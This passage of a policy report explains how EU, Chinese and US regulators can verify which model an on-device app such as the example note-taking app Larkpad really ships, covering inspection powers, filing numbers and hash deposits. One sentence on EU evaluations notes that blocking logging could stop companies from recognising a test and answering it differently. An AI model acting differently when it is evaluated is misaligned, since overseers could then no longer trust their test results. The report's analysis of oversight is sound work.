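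The other exemption covers most fine-tunes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose Larkpad's developer trained on the 40,000 notes three times, and the notes averaged 500 tokens each. That is 60 million tokens, or about 1/70,000 of the 4.2 trillion in the earlier calculation. The developer would have to do more than 20,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

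The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must ensure that a smaller modification complies. The Commission defends the high threshold by arguing that it lets most developers build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Even a developer who exceeded it would only have to document the changes and the new training data. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

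If Larkpad's base model is open, neither its publisher nor the developer has to tell the AI Office which weights are on users' phones.

### What can the AI Office inspect?

The AI Office can request a model's documentation, and it can evaluate the model if the documentation is not enough to judge whether the company has complied. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may ask for the weights, the source code and access to the servers that host the model. They may also ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The regulation has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

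The Commission can make a company turn off any logging that would record the officials' use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This could help prevent companies from recognizing a test and answering it differently. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, after considering whether they have had contracts with the company in at least the previous 12 months.

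Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

The AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance with the EU AI Act, but it can investigate wider risks only for models that pose a systemic risk, which few if any phone models do. A false model name on an app's store page isn't necessarily a breach of the Act's rules on models. The office also has limited staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect.

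The July amendments, titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with a few exceptions, for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. This would include a Google app that uses Gemini Nano, but an independent developer's app that uses the same model would normally come under a national authority.

For the products it supervises, the AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and make it keep data or documents needed for an investigation. An order to keep evidence would partly help with a complaint made in June about a summary from March, if the company still had the March model when the order arrived.

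National authorities supervise apps like Larkpad. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, they can demand technical information, including access to a product's software where they need it to check compliance. They can also obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. An inspector could install Larkpad on an ordinary phone without the developer knowing, then examine the model file. This would be particularly useful against a developer who sent one model to officials and another to customers. Anyone can complain to these authorities, including a user whose only evidence is a failed comparison test. But the authority would be checking compliance with the AI Act, which doesn't require Larkpad to name its model.

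### China's filing numbers

China's rules come closer to requiring a public name. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), or Interim Measures, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and make an official filing.

The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies, describes two procedures. A company with its own model files it with the provincial cyberspace office, which forwards the filing to the national administration. An app that directly calls an already filed model goes through a simpler registration.

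By the end of 2025, companies had filed 748 services and registered 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the filings and three quarters of the registrations came in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 filings and 46 registrations in January and February.

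Since April 2024, the administration has told apps that use a filed model to display the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users can check both the name and the number.

1. The user finds the model's name and number in the app or on its details page.
2. They look for the number in the list on the national administration's website, which it updates regularly.
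3. They compare the model's name and the company with those in the app.

An official could easily use the same list to spot a made-up number, or one that belongs to a different model from the one the app names. The check would not expose an app that displayed a real number for a model it had stopped using or had never used, because the number identifies a filed service rather than a particular file, and the public list has no hashes of weights.

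Chinese officials can also inspect a service directly. The Interim Measures require providers to cooperate, explain their training data and algorithms, and give technical help. This could include showing officials a model. But the Measures don't require a provider to deposit a hash of what it filed, or to keep old versions of the weights. Separate labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require generated files to contain hidden information, including the provider's name or code. This information may help officials find the company behind a file, but it doesn't have to identify the model.

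Neither procedure clearly covers Larkpad, which runs a modified copy of someone else's model on the phone. As a private note-taking app, it might not count as able to influence public opinion. If it did, officials would have to decide whether the modified model still counted as the filed model or needed its own filing.

### The United States acts against false claims

No general federal law requires US developers to name the model in an app. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims, which are those likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. Larkpad's developer should therefore have evidence for the model name on the store page, although no rule specifies a hash or sets how long to keep the file. The FTC can demand documents and other evidence during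 an investigation.

A 2025 case shows how this can apply to claims about a model. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The company also claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to work well only on academic writing. The settlement required Workado to have and keep evidence for future claims about the tool's effectiveness. The FTC could use similar reasoning against a developer who falsely described a fine-tuned model, but no well-known FTC case has centered on a company advertising one model and running another.

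Two California laws require more disclosure. AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data on their websites. It also applies to developers who substantially modify a system, including by fine-tuning it. Larkpad's developer might therefore have to describe the 40,000 notes, but the law doesn't require a hash of the resulting model.

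California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden label that gives the name and version of the system that made a piece of content. This is almost what a regulator needs, but the Act covers images, video and audio but not text, and applies only to providers with more than a million monthly users. A system's weights can also change while its name and version number stay the same. Lawmakers moved the Act's start date to August 2026.

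### The audited model and the shipped one

Even a regulator with full access to a model may test a different version from the one users have. An official might evaluate a 16-bit model on a company's servers in March. The company might then quantize it for phones, prepare versions for several chips and replace them all in May. The official's results would be accurate but might be of little use for judging the model on a cheap phone in June. Patodiya's faulty builds on Ollama show how large the difference can be.

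The Commission's new regulation covers access to a company's model and the servers that host it. It doesn't mention copies on users' devices, so officials would have to connect the two in another way. Mechanisms that companies, researchers and lawmakers have already described offer four partial solutions:

- The developer could deposit a hash of every file it ships. This is close to what the EU's code of practice already involves, except that the code covers the general-purpose model and not each version of an app's fine-tune.
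- The developer could also keep a test copy of each version, or give one to an auditor. Unlike a hash, a copy would let someone repeat a test.
- An evaluation on trusted hardware, as in PAL\*M, could produce a signed statement that ties the test result to the hash of the shipped file.
- Inspectors could install the app on ordinary phones and compare the model file with the deposited hash.

Only the last of these would reveal whether customers received the file that officials tested. The number of phones inspectors need to check depends on what share have the wrong model. If 10% do, 29 randomly chosen phones give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 29 have the right model is 0.9^29, or about 5%. If only 1% do, inspectors need about 300. They could use fewer by deliberately choosing at least one phone for each chip and amount of memory for which the developer ships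 a different file.

Inspectors would also have to access the file, which is difficult on a locked phone. They could require the developer to supply a version of the app that displays the hash, but they would then rely on the developer's code again.

EU law will require more of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Providers will have to register these systems in an EU database with an "unambiguous reference" that makes each one traceable. Authorities will get full access to the documentation and to the training and testing data, and can see the source code if other checks have failed. The Act doesn't require a hash of the weights, even for these systems. The July amendments postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and toys. The rules wouldn't normally cover a note-taking app.

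### Cost, secrecy and frequent updates

Keeping evidence costs little. If Larkpad's developer released a new 2 GB model every month, ten years of models would total 240 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive. Testing every version would cost far more, and few regulators would have the staff. They could record every release but test only some, such as those from the most popular apps and from apps that have drawn complaints. For products under its supervision, the AI Office can already recover the cost of an investigation from a company that broke the rules.

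Trade secrets are a stronger objection to handing over weights than to depositing hashes. A regulator that held test copies of thousands of models would be an attractive target for thieves. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential, but that doesn't stop a break-in. Instead, the developer could keep the copies and the regulator could hold only the hashes, which can't be turned back into the weights. The developer might lose or destroy a copy that would count against it, but the regulator could treat a missing copy as a breach in itself.

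Publishing hashes could still reveal to competitors that two apps use the same model, even if the developers had agreed to keep this private. But anyone who can read the files on a phone can already find this out. It is hard to see why the EU's form withholds the hash from developers who have the file and could compute the hash themselves.

Frequent updates are the hardest problem, because a model can change before its evaluation is finished. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated China's national safety standard for generative AI services as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In its preface to the translation, CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter measures when companies compete so fiercely and replace models so quickly.

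Regulators of riskier products deal with this by agreeing on some changes in advance. Under the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system counts as a "substantial modification" only if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly lets makers of AI medical software submit a plan for future changes along with the product. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application each time.

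A lighter version might work for consumer apps. Larkpad's developer could promise to keep the same base model, at 4 bits or more, and to repeat a fixed set of tests before each release. It would deposit each new hash and the test results. A regulator would need to look closely only if the developer changed the base model or the scores fell. This would not stop a developer from lying about the tests, but it would leave a dated record that an inspector could compare with the file on a phone.
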